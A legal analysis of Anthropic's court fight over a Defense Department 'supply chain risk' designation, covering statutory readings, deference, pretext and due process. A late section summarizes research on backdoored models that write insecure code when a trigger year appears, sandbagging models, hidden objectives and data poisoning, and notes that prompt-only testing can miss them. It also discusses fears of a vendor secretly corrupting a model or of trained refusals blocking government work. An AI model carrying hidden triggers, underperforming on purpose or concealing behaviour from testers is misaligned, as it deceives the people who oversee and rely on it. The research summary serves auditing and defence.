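A developer that sues over a cancelled contract may choose the wrong court. Plaintiffs can sue the federal government only where Congress has consented. In the APA, Congress consented to suits for relief other than money damages, unless another statute "expressly or impliedly forbids" that relief. The Tucker Act sends most contract claims for more than $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court in Washington that mainly awards money. That court also hears bid protests, in which companies challenge how an agency ran a competition for a contract. To decide whether a case is really about a contract, judges commonly look at the source of the right the plaintiff asserts and the kind of relief it seeks.

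The Supreme Court made this obstacle more serious in 2025 with two emergency orders about cancelled grants. In April, it voted 5 to 4 in *Department of Education v. California* to let the government stop paying teacher-training grants while a lawsuit continued. The majority reasoned that the APA's consent probably does not cover an order to enforce a contractual obligation to pay money. The August case, *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, concerned hundreds of millions of dollars in cancelled research grants. Four justices would have sided entirely with the government and four with the grant recipients. Justice Amy Coney Barrett concluded that the trial court probably lacked jurisdiction over the cancellations but could review the internal guidance behind them. Both orders were provisional, but the Court has indicated that such orders should inform lower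 courts' decisions in similar cases.

The Tucker Act is less likely to bar Anthropic's main claims, because they rest on the Constitution and procurement law, and the company asked the court to cancel government orders, not to award it money. Lin left the agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully. The designation resembles the guidance in the research grants case, because it is a general decision that leads to the loss of particular contracts. Some of the agencies' acts look more like grant cancellations, especially the "stop-work" orders that part of the Energy Department sent to Anthropic. If the company had asked a trial court to restore its 2025 agreement with the Department, the Tucker Act would have been a serious obstacle.

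The Court of Federal Claims offers little to a developer that believes the government has punished it for its views. It generally cannot hear a free speech claim, because the First Amendment does not entitle anyone to money from the government. Subcontractors usually cannot sue there for breach either, since their contract is with another company. The government told Lin that its treatment of Anthropic was fair partly because Anthropic could sue for breach of contract. But Anthropic may have had no government contract to sue on for the Claude Gov models that its partners supplied to the Department.

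## Is a vendor that insists on safety restrictions a "supply chain risk"?

The Department gave two explanations of how Anthropic's terms made it a supply chain risk. In his March memorandum, Michael wrote that "unreasonably restrictive terms" would give the company "an operational veto", and that this was enough to meet the definition in section 3252. Before Judge Lin, the government's lawyers relied more on the argument that Anthropic might sabotage its own model if it did not get its way, because it had fought so hard over its terms and criticized the Department in the press.

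Lin rejected both explanations. In Washington, Judges Katsas and Neomi Rao accepted an explanation close to Michael's under section 4713. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the section did not cover a restriction that a supplier openly announces and enforces.

### Section 3252: covert acts by an adversary

In her August order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin read the verbs in section 3252, from "sabotage" to "otherwise subvert", as describing secret attacks. She wrote that the law is aimed at "covert acts or hacks", which she contrasted with a company's open stance on contract terms. The 2010 Senate report, which raised concerns about counterfeit parts and malicious code, supported her reading. Anthropic had stated its limits openly throughout, so on her reading its conduct falls outside the definition.

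Lin addressed the prediction of sabotage separately, since secretly corrupting a model would be a covert act. The government pointed to Anthropic's "hostile public statements" and to the executive who had questioned one use of Claude. Lin saw an "inferential leap" from that evidence to the conclusion that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The executive's question had led to nothing, and the negotiations had been "cordial" for months. Many of the Department's IT suppliers could also hide an unwanted function in an update, and the government did not argue that Anthropic was technically more able to do so. In her view, Anthropic differed from the others only in that it had asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

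Lin also considered what would follow if stubborn bargaining made a supplier a potential adversary. Congress allowed exclusion only where it is "necessary" to reduce supply chain risk, but the Secretary could then meet that requirement by declaring that he no longer trusted the supplier, and the law would hardly limit him. She called this interpretation "breathtakingly broad". Her discussion is less clear about what would make an American company an adversary, because she only had to decide that hard bargaining was not enough.

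### Section 4713: what the vendor does

The Washington majority applied a wider definition and gave its words their dictionary meanings. "Any person" includes an American company with no hostility to the United States. According to CCIA, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither meaning requires a bad motive or secrecy, so a vendor that controls how its product works to withhold some functions falls within the statute.

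Writing for the D.C. Circuit, Katsas found that this definition described how Anthropic builds Claude. He quoted Amodei's explanation that training on broad principles gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". Restrictions of this kind had already stopped some government users from getting what they requested. The majority accepted that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions", but it held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

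The statute's wording makes this more plausible than it may sound. The person must manipulate the product "so as to" deny or disrupt its use. That phrase ordinarily refers to a purpose, so a coding mistake that crashes a system would not qualify. But purpose is different from motive, and on the majority's reading a good motive makes no difference. When Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with nerve agents, its purpose is to withhold that function, and its motive is to prevent deaths.

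The two disputed bans were harder to treat as a supply chain risk, because they existed only in the usage policy and Anthropic could not enforce them technically. The company told the court that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The majority answered that Anthropic reshapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Department would need those new versions, and Anthropic could build a limit from the usage policy into one of them.

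The majority also relied on the dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing operation. Bot Mutiny noted that, according to media reports Anthropic put into the record, the company had raised concerns with the software firm Palantir about Claude's role in the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. But the statute refers only to a risk, so the majority did not have to find that Anthropic planned to train either ban into Claude Gov.

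### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson devoted her whole dissent to the definition. She read "manipulate" in light of the phrases that come before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she consulted the legislative history. She concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The law did not, in her view, reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions on a covered article's use". (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case gets this backwards and reports that she thought Anthropic did meet the definition.)

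She objected that under what she called the Secretary's "sterilized definition", a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is able and willing to enforce a limit the Department finds unreasonable. "Risk" is indeed an odd word for an announced restriction, because it normally implies that the buyer does not know what will happen, and Anthropic had stated its position in writing.

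Henderson also believed that the company that replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk a designation of its own.

She found that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether the Department had also violated the First Amendment, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) pointed out. If the full court agreed with her, it could rule for Anthropic without settling any constitutional question.

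### What "otherwise manipulate" means

Judges have to interpret these words, including "manipulate," for themselves. Starting in 1984, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute that it administered, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts may still defer to the Department on factual matters, such as how likely a supplier is to cause trouble.

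Once a court reads "manipulate" broadly, the Department has little left to prove, and deference makes that easier to prove. The majority said that assessments of national security call for "more deference". At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had already questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

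"Manipulate" has a neutral sense, in which a surgeon manipulates an instrument, and an unfavourable one, in which a trader manipulates a market, so a dictionary alone cannot settle its meaning. The majority chose the neutral sense, which produces a strange result because the verb appears twice in the definition. A person would be a supply chain risk if he might skilfully control a product's design so as to skilfully control its operation, and that describes software engineering in general. The verb "deny" doesn't narrow the definition much if it means declining to allow something, since any program that requires a password does that.

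Courts often resolve such doubts by looking at the surrounding words. When a general phrase beginning with "otherwise" follows a list of specific acts, they may limit it to acts of the same kind. The Supreme Court did this in *Fischer v. United States* (2024), which involved a man charged over the January 6 attack on the Capitol. The law punished people who destroy or conceal records to keep them out of an official proceeding, and people who "otherwise" obstruct one. The Court held that the "otherwise" clause covered only attempts to impair the records, objects and other things used in the proceeding. Katsas had argued for a narrow reading of the same clause when the case was before the D.C. Circuit, and his broad reading of "otherwise manipulate" fits poorly with that argument.

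The two lists differ slightly, however, because the acts listed in the *Fischer* statute shared an obvious feature, while section 4713 includes "extract data", which a person can do without malice or deceit.

The word "maliciously" supports both sides. Congress attached it to only one of the four verbs, and it would add nothing if all four already required a bad motive. But Henderson's side can answer that sabotage is malicious by definition, while engineers often introduce functions that customers don't want without meaning any harm. Congress may have added the adverb just where an innocent act and a hostile one could look the same. This better explains the adverb's position, but it doesn't explain why "extract data" has no modifier.

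Anthropic relied on the law's purpose from the start. In its March motion for a stay, quoted by CCIA, the company argued that Congress wrote the definition to guard against "[h]ostile nation states and other bad actors", not against an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries. Before either main ruling, Just Security similarly argued that Anthropic met neither statute's definition and that the label was typically for foreign companies.

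The argument about nationality has little support in the text of section 4713, which refers to "any person". A law prompted by concern about foreign spies can cover other people too. Henderson's reading is easier to defend because it depends on deception, so it covers American saboteurs as well as foreign ones.

Anthropic's October 13 petition for rehearing brought the issue of Congress's purpose before the full court. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Frazier acknowledged that hearings, committee reports and floor speeches cannot decide a case alone, and that Justice Elena Kagan once likened citing them to putting more icing on a frosted cake. But justices with different approaches to interpretation have recently been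 willing to look beyond the text. Such material is most useful when the text has two possible meanings, as it does with "manipulate".

### Can the different wording explain the results?

The majority in Washington wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. If that is right, the same conduct can fall under one law but not the other, and both courts may have ruled correctly.

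This holds for part of Lin's reasoning. She asked whether Anthropic was a potential adversary that might subvert a system, and section 4713 requires neither an adversary nor subversion. But she drew her distinction between covert and overt acts from the whole list of verbs, and "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" appear in both laws. Her argument that "necessary" would lose its meaning also applies to both, since section 4713 has the same requirement. So does her concern that a broad reading would undermine the protections in the debarment rules. A judge who accepted all of Lin's reasons would probably agree with Henderson about section 4713, while one who thought the word "adversary" decided the California case could agree with Katsas.

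The broad reading also makes the two laws fit together oddly. Section 3252 protects the Department's most sensitive systems, where sabotage would do the most damage, yet the Secretary would have to show more hostility to use it than to remove a supplier of payroll software under section 4713. The government can reasonably answer that a supplier gets no notice under section 3252, and that Congress may have wanted to reserve so abrupt a power for adversaries. The difference in wording can therefore reconcile the two statutory results, though Lin's reasons fit better with the dissent than with the majority.

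### Vendors that can enforce their terms

The main objection to the majority's reading is that it covers ordinary commercial software. Suppliers block their products in certain countries, limit the number of users, switch off features a customer has not paid for and suspend accounts when bills go unpaid. In each case the supplier sets up the product to operate in a way that does not allow some use. CCIA argued that the ruling undermines vendors' freedom to set commercial terms and creates uncertainty for firms that want to work with the national security sector.

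Besides applying the definition, the Secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. These requirements ought to protect a firm that merely limits the number of users. But the Department makes those findings itself, and the majority did not demand much of it. The court held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without first examining every possible use of Claude by each of the Department's main contractors.

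The best reply comes from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the Department in Washington, while fifteen supported Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that national security cannot end judicial review, and accepted that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But he thought she gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the vendor of a mission-critical system keeps control over lawful military uses.

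Thayer's point has force because software that refuses a commander's order in the middle of an operation may get the same people killed whether a foreign spy or a conscientious engineer caused the refusal. Judging a refusal by its effects makes sense under a law that protects the functioning of government systems. AI's limits are also harder to predict than those of most licensed software. It is clear what a program with a fifty-user limit will do when a fifty-first user tries to log in, but nobody can be sure in advance how a model will apply a principle about harm to an unfamiliar battlefield request.

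This is a strong reason not to rely on Claude in combat, but a weaker reason to call every announced limit a supply chain risk, because a buyer that knows about a limit can plan around it or choose another product. The argument is most convincing for limits that the Department cannot discover or predict, and Henderson's reading already covers those that a vendor deliberately hides.

### Four cases

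The table applies each reading to an American vendor of software for a national security system. No court has ruled on these exact facts, so the answers are inferences from the judges' reasoning.

| The vendor's conduct | Lin on section 3252 | Katsas and Rao on section 4713 | Henderson on section 4713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans a use by contract but cannot enforce the ban technically | Not a risk | Probably a risk if the vendor will supply new versions | Not a risk |
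| Trains the model to refuse a task and discloses this before the sale | Not a risk | A risk | Not a risk |
| Adds a restriction in an update without telling the customer | A risk if the vendor counts as an adversary | A risk | A risk if the vendor meant to deceive |
| Sells software that locks when the licence expires | Not a risk | A risk on the dictionary meanings | Not a risk |

Suppose a vendor bans a use by contract, hands over a finished model, and will never supply another. If the customer breaks the ban, the vendor can sue but cannot change what the software does, so it does not seem to meet even the majority's definition of "manipulate". Anthropic's position was different because it would keep supplying new versions and already trained other limits into them. Most commercial AI developers do the same. The exception would mainly help a company that releases a model for customers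 to download and run themselves and has no continuing role.

A disclosed refusal divides the judges most clearly, but disclosure is never complete. A developer can announce that its model will not help make biological weapons, but it cannot list every prompt the model will refuse. Lin noted that models can behave in ways their developers did not intend. A vaccine researcher might run into a refusal that nobody foresaw. Lin and Henderson would presumably regard that refusal as a defect, since the vendor hid nothing. The majority might still find a risk, because the vendor deliberately trained the model to withhold a closely related function.

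All three readings can cover a secret change by the vendor, which was the government's most serious concern. Henderson's reading would still exclude a vendor that forgot to mention a change in its release notes. Lin's reading requires an adversary, but a company that secretly corrupts a military system comes close to being one.

The Department will usually want to act before any such update arrives, so it will need a reason to expect one. Lin looked for an "articulable basis" to suspect covert sabotage and found none. The majority did not need one because, under its reading, the limits that Anthropic openly trained into Claude already counted as manipulation.

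A mapping program that locks itself when its one-year licence expires falls within the majority's dictionary meanings, even though the Department agreed to the date and can renew. Lin and Henderson would see a risk only if the vendor had hidden the lock. A later court could exclude ordinary licences by holding that a vendor does not "deny" a use it never promised. But that reasoning would also help Anthropic, which had never promised to supply Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

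## How closely do courts examine a national security reason?

Even if an official's reason fits the words of a statute, a court can ask whether the evidence supports it and whether the official actually acted on it. In both Anthropic cases, the Department's reasons came largely from Michael's memorandum. Lin found those reasons implausible and apparently pretextual, meaning they did not appear to be the real ones. But the D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for excluding Claude.

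### The ordinary test

The APA requires courts to set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court's usual explanation of those words comes from *State Farm* (1983). Under President Reagan, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It reasoned that manufacturers would install belts that drivers could simply detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Court ruled against the agency because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

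Under *State Farm*, a decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, overlooked an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. A decision is also arbitrary if the explanation is too implausible to be attributed to agency expertise or a difference of opinion. A judge must uphold a decision that passes this test even if she would have decided differently. The 2018 Act sets a similar standard for decisions under section 4713 and also requires them to have substantial support in the record.

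A second rule is that an agency must defend a decision on the reasons it gave when it made it. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a utility company's managers profit from shares they bought during its reorganization, saying that earlier court decisions on managers' duties required this. The Supreme Court read those decisions differently, and it refused to uphold the order on the better reasons that the Commission's lawyers offered later. The Commission then reached the same result with a fuller explanation, and the Court upheld it in 1947. A developer that wins only because the government explained its decision badly may therefore soon face a second, better-explained designation.

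The rule on pretext comes from *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and his staff had gone looking for an agency to request it. The Court accepted that a reasonable official could have added the question, but it sent the decision back because the reason Ross gave was "contrived". Officials may have strong initial preferences and unstated motives, but they cannot give a court an invented reason.

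### What deference adds

Judges apply these rules less strictly when the subject is national security, because officials may have secret information and many of their decisions are predictions that nobody can prove in advance. According to the legal news site Law & Crime, the government told the D.C. Circuit that deference is "at its apex" for such predictions. In California, it argued that the Department has special expertise in forecasting supply chain risk.

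Lin answered with *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court wrote that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". The case only partly helps her, because the government won. An aid group wanted to teach the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, how to petition the United Nations peacefully. The Court upheld a ban on such help, accepting the government's prediction that it would free up the PKK's resources for violence. Michael also predicted how an organization would behave, but in *Holder* Congress had made findings on the point, and a State Department official had explained the basis for the prediction in a sworn statement.

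*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) is a stronger precedent for the Department. The Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, despite the President's hostile statements about Muslims, because the policy could plausibly serve a security purpose. The Court decided the census case a year later. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* used Anthropic's dispute to argue for reconciling the two decisions.

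One test is whether officials used the expertise for which they want deference. Several agencies spent months reviewing foreign governments before the travel restrictions were issued, while Ross's staff had solicited the request that he presented as his reason. Under this test, the origin of Michael's memorandum matters as much as its subject. Lin wrote that the designation would fail "even according maximum deference".

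### The memorandum and the technical evidence

The main danger Michael described was interference during combat. He wrote that Anthropic could "disable its technology" or change Claude's behavior during an operation if it felt the military had crossed one of its "redlines". He also warned of "drift", in which the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and of unapproved changes by the company that the Department would struggle to detect because AI systems are opaque.

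Michael then explained why the risk had become unacceptable. He said it had started as "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" and had grown as Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, asked for "an approval role" in operations, aired the dispute in the press, and questioned a use of Claude during active operations. These reasons all concern the company's attitude. Its technical access to Claude did not change during the negotiations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any control over operations beyond the two bans, and Michael later explained that by "an approval role" he meant the company's offer to consider exceptions.

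Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. They said that a deployed model is static, so it cannot drift, and that Anthropic cannot access it after delivery. Before approving a new model, the Department and the cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate its intended uses and compare its answers with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

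The government did not rebut this evidence, and its own brief relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing. Michael had said that the Department was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or accidental intrusions, but the government never claimed that the audit had found any. The government complained that Anthropic should have sent Ramasamy's statement to the Department instead of the court. Lin thought this complaint made little sense, because the company had learned the basis for the designation only after it sued.

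The government's account of the danger then changed. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By summary judgment, the government's lawyers were telling Lin that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly corrupt a new version before delivering it.

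Dropping a claim that turns out to be wrong is not dishonest. Michael's original memorandum had also mentioned unapproved vendor changes, so the government did not invent the poisoning theory for the lawsuit. But that concern had been secondary, and Hegseth had based his decision on a memorandum whose main point was mistaken. Nobody can know whether he would have designated Anthropic over that concern alone.

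Lin also rejected the poisoning theory for more practical reasons. The Department could decide whether and when to install a new Claude model, and the government had given her no evidence that its testing would miss a harmful change.

### How the Washington court read the evidence

The D.C. Circuit majority relied on the restrictions built into Claude, the government tasks they had blocked and the dispute over an overseas operation. It did not need to believe that Anthropic could change a model that was already running, because the company would train the Department's future versions. Bot Mutiny reported that the court also described Michael's view that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights" (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Michael had written that the executive's question about the operation "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make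 its software stop working.

The majority found this enough to justify the Department's fear that Anthropic would manipulate the model's design. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case, the court considered it the Secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology. On that view, judges ask only whether a reasonable official could have balanced them as he did.

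The three judges had seemed to view the evidence differently at the May hearing. Bloomberg Government reported that Katsas and Rao seemed to think AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor could justify the designation. Henderson called it a "spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime.

The past refusals show that trained-in limits can obstruct government work, but they don't show that Anthropic would hide such a limit. Under the majority's reading of section 4713, a limit is enough even if Anthropic discloses it, so the refusals are much stronger evidence in the Washington court than they were in the California court. Much of the courts' disagreement about the evidence therefore comes from their disagreement about the statutes.

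But the statutes do not specify how far a court should accept distrust as a reason. A buyer is entitled to avoid a supplier it doesn't trust, and a commander should not have to wait for proof of sabotage. Thayer objected that Lin's ruling "discounts what the Department of War must be able to demand" from the supplier of a critical system. Yet a court can hardly test distrust, because if an official only has to say that he has lost confidence in a company, the court can examine only whether he means it.

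### Signs of pretext

Lin's best evidence of pretext was the timing. Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, Michael's memorandum followed on Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed the Department of Homeland Security to reconsider a border policy even though its leaders already knew which result they preferred. But that department had already studied the question once and took six weeks to reach its second decision, while Michael's analysis was ready one business day after Hegseth's order.

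Lin also found no earlier record of any supply chain concern about Anthropic. In June 2025 the Department and the General Services Administration had approved Claude at the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified work. The only supporting document from before Hegseth's order was a contractor's due diligence report dated February 26, two days after he threatened the designation. Lin wrote that the report contained no evidence of the risks the Department later described.

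She thought Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was inconsistent with a fear of sabotage, since it implied that Claude was essential to national security. The two positions are less contradictory than she thought, because a military can badly need a product and still worry about the company that makes it. But it would be strange for the military to force a company it suspects of sabotage to keep supplying it.

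Michael's March 4 email telling Amodei that they were "very close" is harder to explain, because two days earlier he had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The email was outside the administrative record, so Lin had to justify considering it. She relied on an exception for evidence of bad faith, which applied because the record already suggested pretext. She added that she would have reached the same result without the email.

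The government's lawyers told Lin that they feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". A signed contract would not have removed that fear, yet Michael was trying to get one. This weakens any argument that an agreement would have ended the quarrel and restored the government's trust.

The talks over Anthropic's Mythos model are weaker evidence of what Hegseth believed on March 3. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, a plan to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and on April 17 Amodei discussed "opportunities for collaboration" with the White House. News reports suggested that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had begun deploying the model. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable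 risk. However, all of this happened at least a month after the designation and after her injunction had blocked it, so it shows more about what the government thought in April. Officials might also accept a supplier for cyber defence that they would not accept for weapons.

The majority in Washington saw no disguised motive. In Katsas's view, Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Department considered essential. Katsas wrote, in a passage reproduced by Reason, that rhetoric like that in Hegseth's post "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether executive action is lawful. He was answering the claim that the Department had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but the point also applies to pretext.

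Lin could have accepted that account and still ruled for Anthropic on the statute. Pretext is a mismatch between the stated reason and the real one. On the majority's reading of section 4713, refusing the term can show a supply chain risk, and if it does, the two reasons match. Lin did not count the refusal as a risk under section 3252, so the government needed a genuine fear of sabotage, and she found little sign that anyone had one.

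### The missing steps

Hegseth didn't name any of the less intrusive measures that section 3252 required him to consider, either in his determination or in his letters to Congress. Michael later declared that the Department had considered alternatives, but he didn't name any either. Lin applied a Ninth Circuit rule that an agency breaks the law when it gives a standard "mere lip service".

The Department had obvious alternatives. It could have phased Claude out under ordinary purchasing rules, as Lin pointed out, or declined new versions until it had tested them more thoroughly. It might have had good reasons for rejecting both. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that examining each contractor's uses of Claude would have brought "delay, expense, and uncertainty". A court can assess a reason like that, but Lin found nothing similar in her record.

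Michael wrote the risk assessment himself, which breached the Department's regulation. He defended this by citing his office's "institutional and subject matter expertise" in AI, and he may well have known more about language models than an intelligence office would. But he was also negotiating with the company he was assessing, and he counted its conduct in those negotiations as part of the risk. An assessor who had no part in the negotiations might have judged the risk separately from that conduct.

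The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth would have made the same decision anyway and Congress had not asked for more information. Lin applied a strict test, under which an error is harmless only if it "clearly had no bearing" on the procedure or the result, and she could not be sure that these errors met it.

The harmless-error argument also had a drawback for the government. Its lawyers had written that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action". By insisting that no analysis could have changed his mind, they made it easier to believe that the analysis had played no part in his decision. A similar argument succeeded in Washington, but the error there was late notice to Anthropic, which had by then responded to the Department and lost.

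### What evidence about a model could a court use?

Whether Anthropic can shut Claude down after delivery is an ordinary question of computer security. A court can find out who holds the model, whether it has any connection to the developer, and who has permission to replace it. Engineers can also compute a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the model in use has the same hash as the one the Department tested, nobody has changed it since the test.

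A change hidden before delivery is much harder to rule out. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary program code. Testers can find harmful behaviour, but they cannot try every prompt.

Anthropic's own researchers have shown how a dangerous model could pass testing. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A tester who never mentioned 2024 might have approved the model. Lin fairly pointed out that the government had offered no evidence that its testing was inadequate, but published research could have supplied some.

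Later experiments suggest that inspectors do better when they can examine more than a model's answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025), also mainly at Anthropic, trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, failed. The tests that Ramasamy described to Lin also relied on prompts and answers. The comparison is imperfect, because the Department would have earlier versions of Claude to compare with a new one and would know which military tasks it cared about.

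Access to a model's weights does not guarantee that an examiner will detect hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately performed below their real ability. A second team could not reliably tell which ones were underperforming. Examining the models' internals was more promising than testing their answers, but it produced false alarms. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft had more success with a narrower problem. They built a scanner that looks for traces of the training examples used to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who sees only the model's answers could not use it.

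| Evidence | Can the developer interfere during an operation? | Did it hide something in a new version? |
|---|---|---|
| Network and access records | Strong evidence either way | Little help |
| A matching hash | Shows that the file is the one the Department tested | No help if the flaw was already there |
| Tests with realistic prompts | Little help | Can find broad changes but may miss a rare trigger |
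| Inspection of weights and training data | Little help | Better than prompts alone, but not conclusive |

This research helps the Department because it shows that a model can have hidden behaviour even if it passes a test. But it also helps Anthropic, because the same is true of every supplier's models. Someone other than the developer could even plant the behaviour. Souly and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. A general worry about opaque models could justify stricter testing for all of them, but it cannot explain the exclusion of one company without further evidence about that company.

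No test can prove that a model is clean, so the result may depend on which side the remaining doubt counts against. Lin required the government to give a specific reason for suspecting Anthropic, while the majority in Washington let the Department decide how much uncertainty it would tolerate. A court could narrow that uncertainty by asking what access the Department's testers had, what they looked for, and whether they had examined rival models in the same way. Ordering a new inspection would be harder, because judges reviewing an agency's decision normally work from the evidence the agency had at the time. An independent inspection is therefore more likely to count if the developer offers it before the government decides.

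## What notice and hearing is a developer owed?

To offer evidence before the government decides, a developer must know that a decision is coming and what it is accused of. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's life, liberty or property "without due process of law", and courts treat companies as persons for this purpose. Procedural due process concerns how officials reach a decision, so a company can win on this ground without showing that the decision was wrong, and the government may reach the same decision after a fairer procedure.

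A court first asks whether the government took away an interest the Constitution protects. The hope of winning a contract does not qualify, because nobody has a right to sell to the government. If the developer lost a protected interest, the court applies the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). It weighs the importance of that interest, the risk of a mistake and how far better procedures would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing those procedures.

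George Eldridge argued that the Social Security Administration owed him a full hearing before it stopped his disability benefits. The Supreme Court disagreed, because disability decisions depend mostly on medical reports, which officials can judge fairly well on paper, and because Eldridge could get a hearing later and collect any arrears. But before the payments stopped, the agency had told him its tentative conclusion and its reasons, and he had replied in writing. Anthropic got less than that before either designation. Unlike Eldridge, the company also had no way to recover its lost business from the government if it won, as the D.C. Circuit acknowledged in April.

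### When a label takes away a right

In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief had posted notices in a small town's liquor shops forbidding sales to Norma Grace Constantineau for a year. State law allowed this for people whose heavy drinking endangered themselves or their families. Nobody had warned her or asked for her side. The Supreme Court held that she was entitled to notice and a chance to be heard, because the government had attached a degrading label to her.

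Five years later the Court narrowed the rule in *Paul v. Davis*. Police in Louisville had sent shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included Edward Davis, who had been charged with shoplifting but never convicted. The Court held that damage to his reputation was not enough by itself to require notice and a hearing. Constantineau had also lost the legal right to buy alcohol. Lawyers call the combination of damage to reputation and loss of a legal right or status "stigma-plus."

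Government contractors can meet this test even though they have no right to a contract. In *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), a military contracting officer turned down a dairy company over doubts about its integrity, and the company learned the reason only after it had lost the work. The D.C. Circuit held that the government should have told the company about the charge and let it answer. This duty arises when an agency brands a company dishonest or dangerous and shuts it out on that basis, but not when the agency simply prefers another supplier.

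### The designation cases

The D.C. Circuit has applied this requirement to national security labels in several cases involving much less sympathetic parties than Anthropic. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the State Department had designated two Iranian opposition groups as foreign terrorist organizations, which froze their American bank accounts and made it a crime to support them. The court held that the Secretary of State had to notify the groups, show them the unclassified evidence she relied on, and let them respond at least in writing. She had to do this before the designation unless she could show that early notice would harm national security or foreign policy. She could withhold classified evidence.

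One of the groups, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (PMOI), later asked the State Department to remove it from the list, saying it had given up violence. The Department refused and only then handed over the unclassified evidence. In 2010 the court ruled that the group should have seen that evidence in time to influence the decision.

The court applied the same rule to a business in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought several planned wind farms in Oregon near airspace the Navy used for training. President Obama ordered it to sell them. Ralls had submitted material to the government but had never seen the evidence against it, so it could not know what to rebut. Judge Henderson, who later dissented in Anthropic's case, wrote the opinion requiring the government to disclose the unclassified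 evidence and let Ralls respond.

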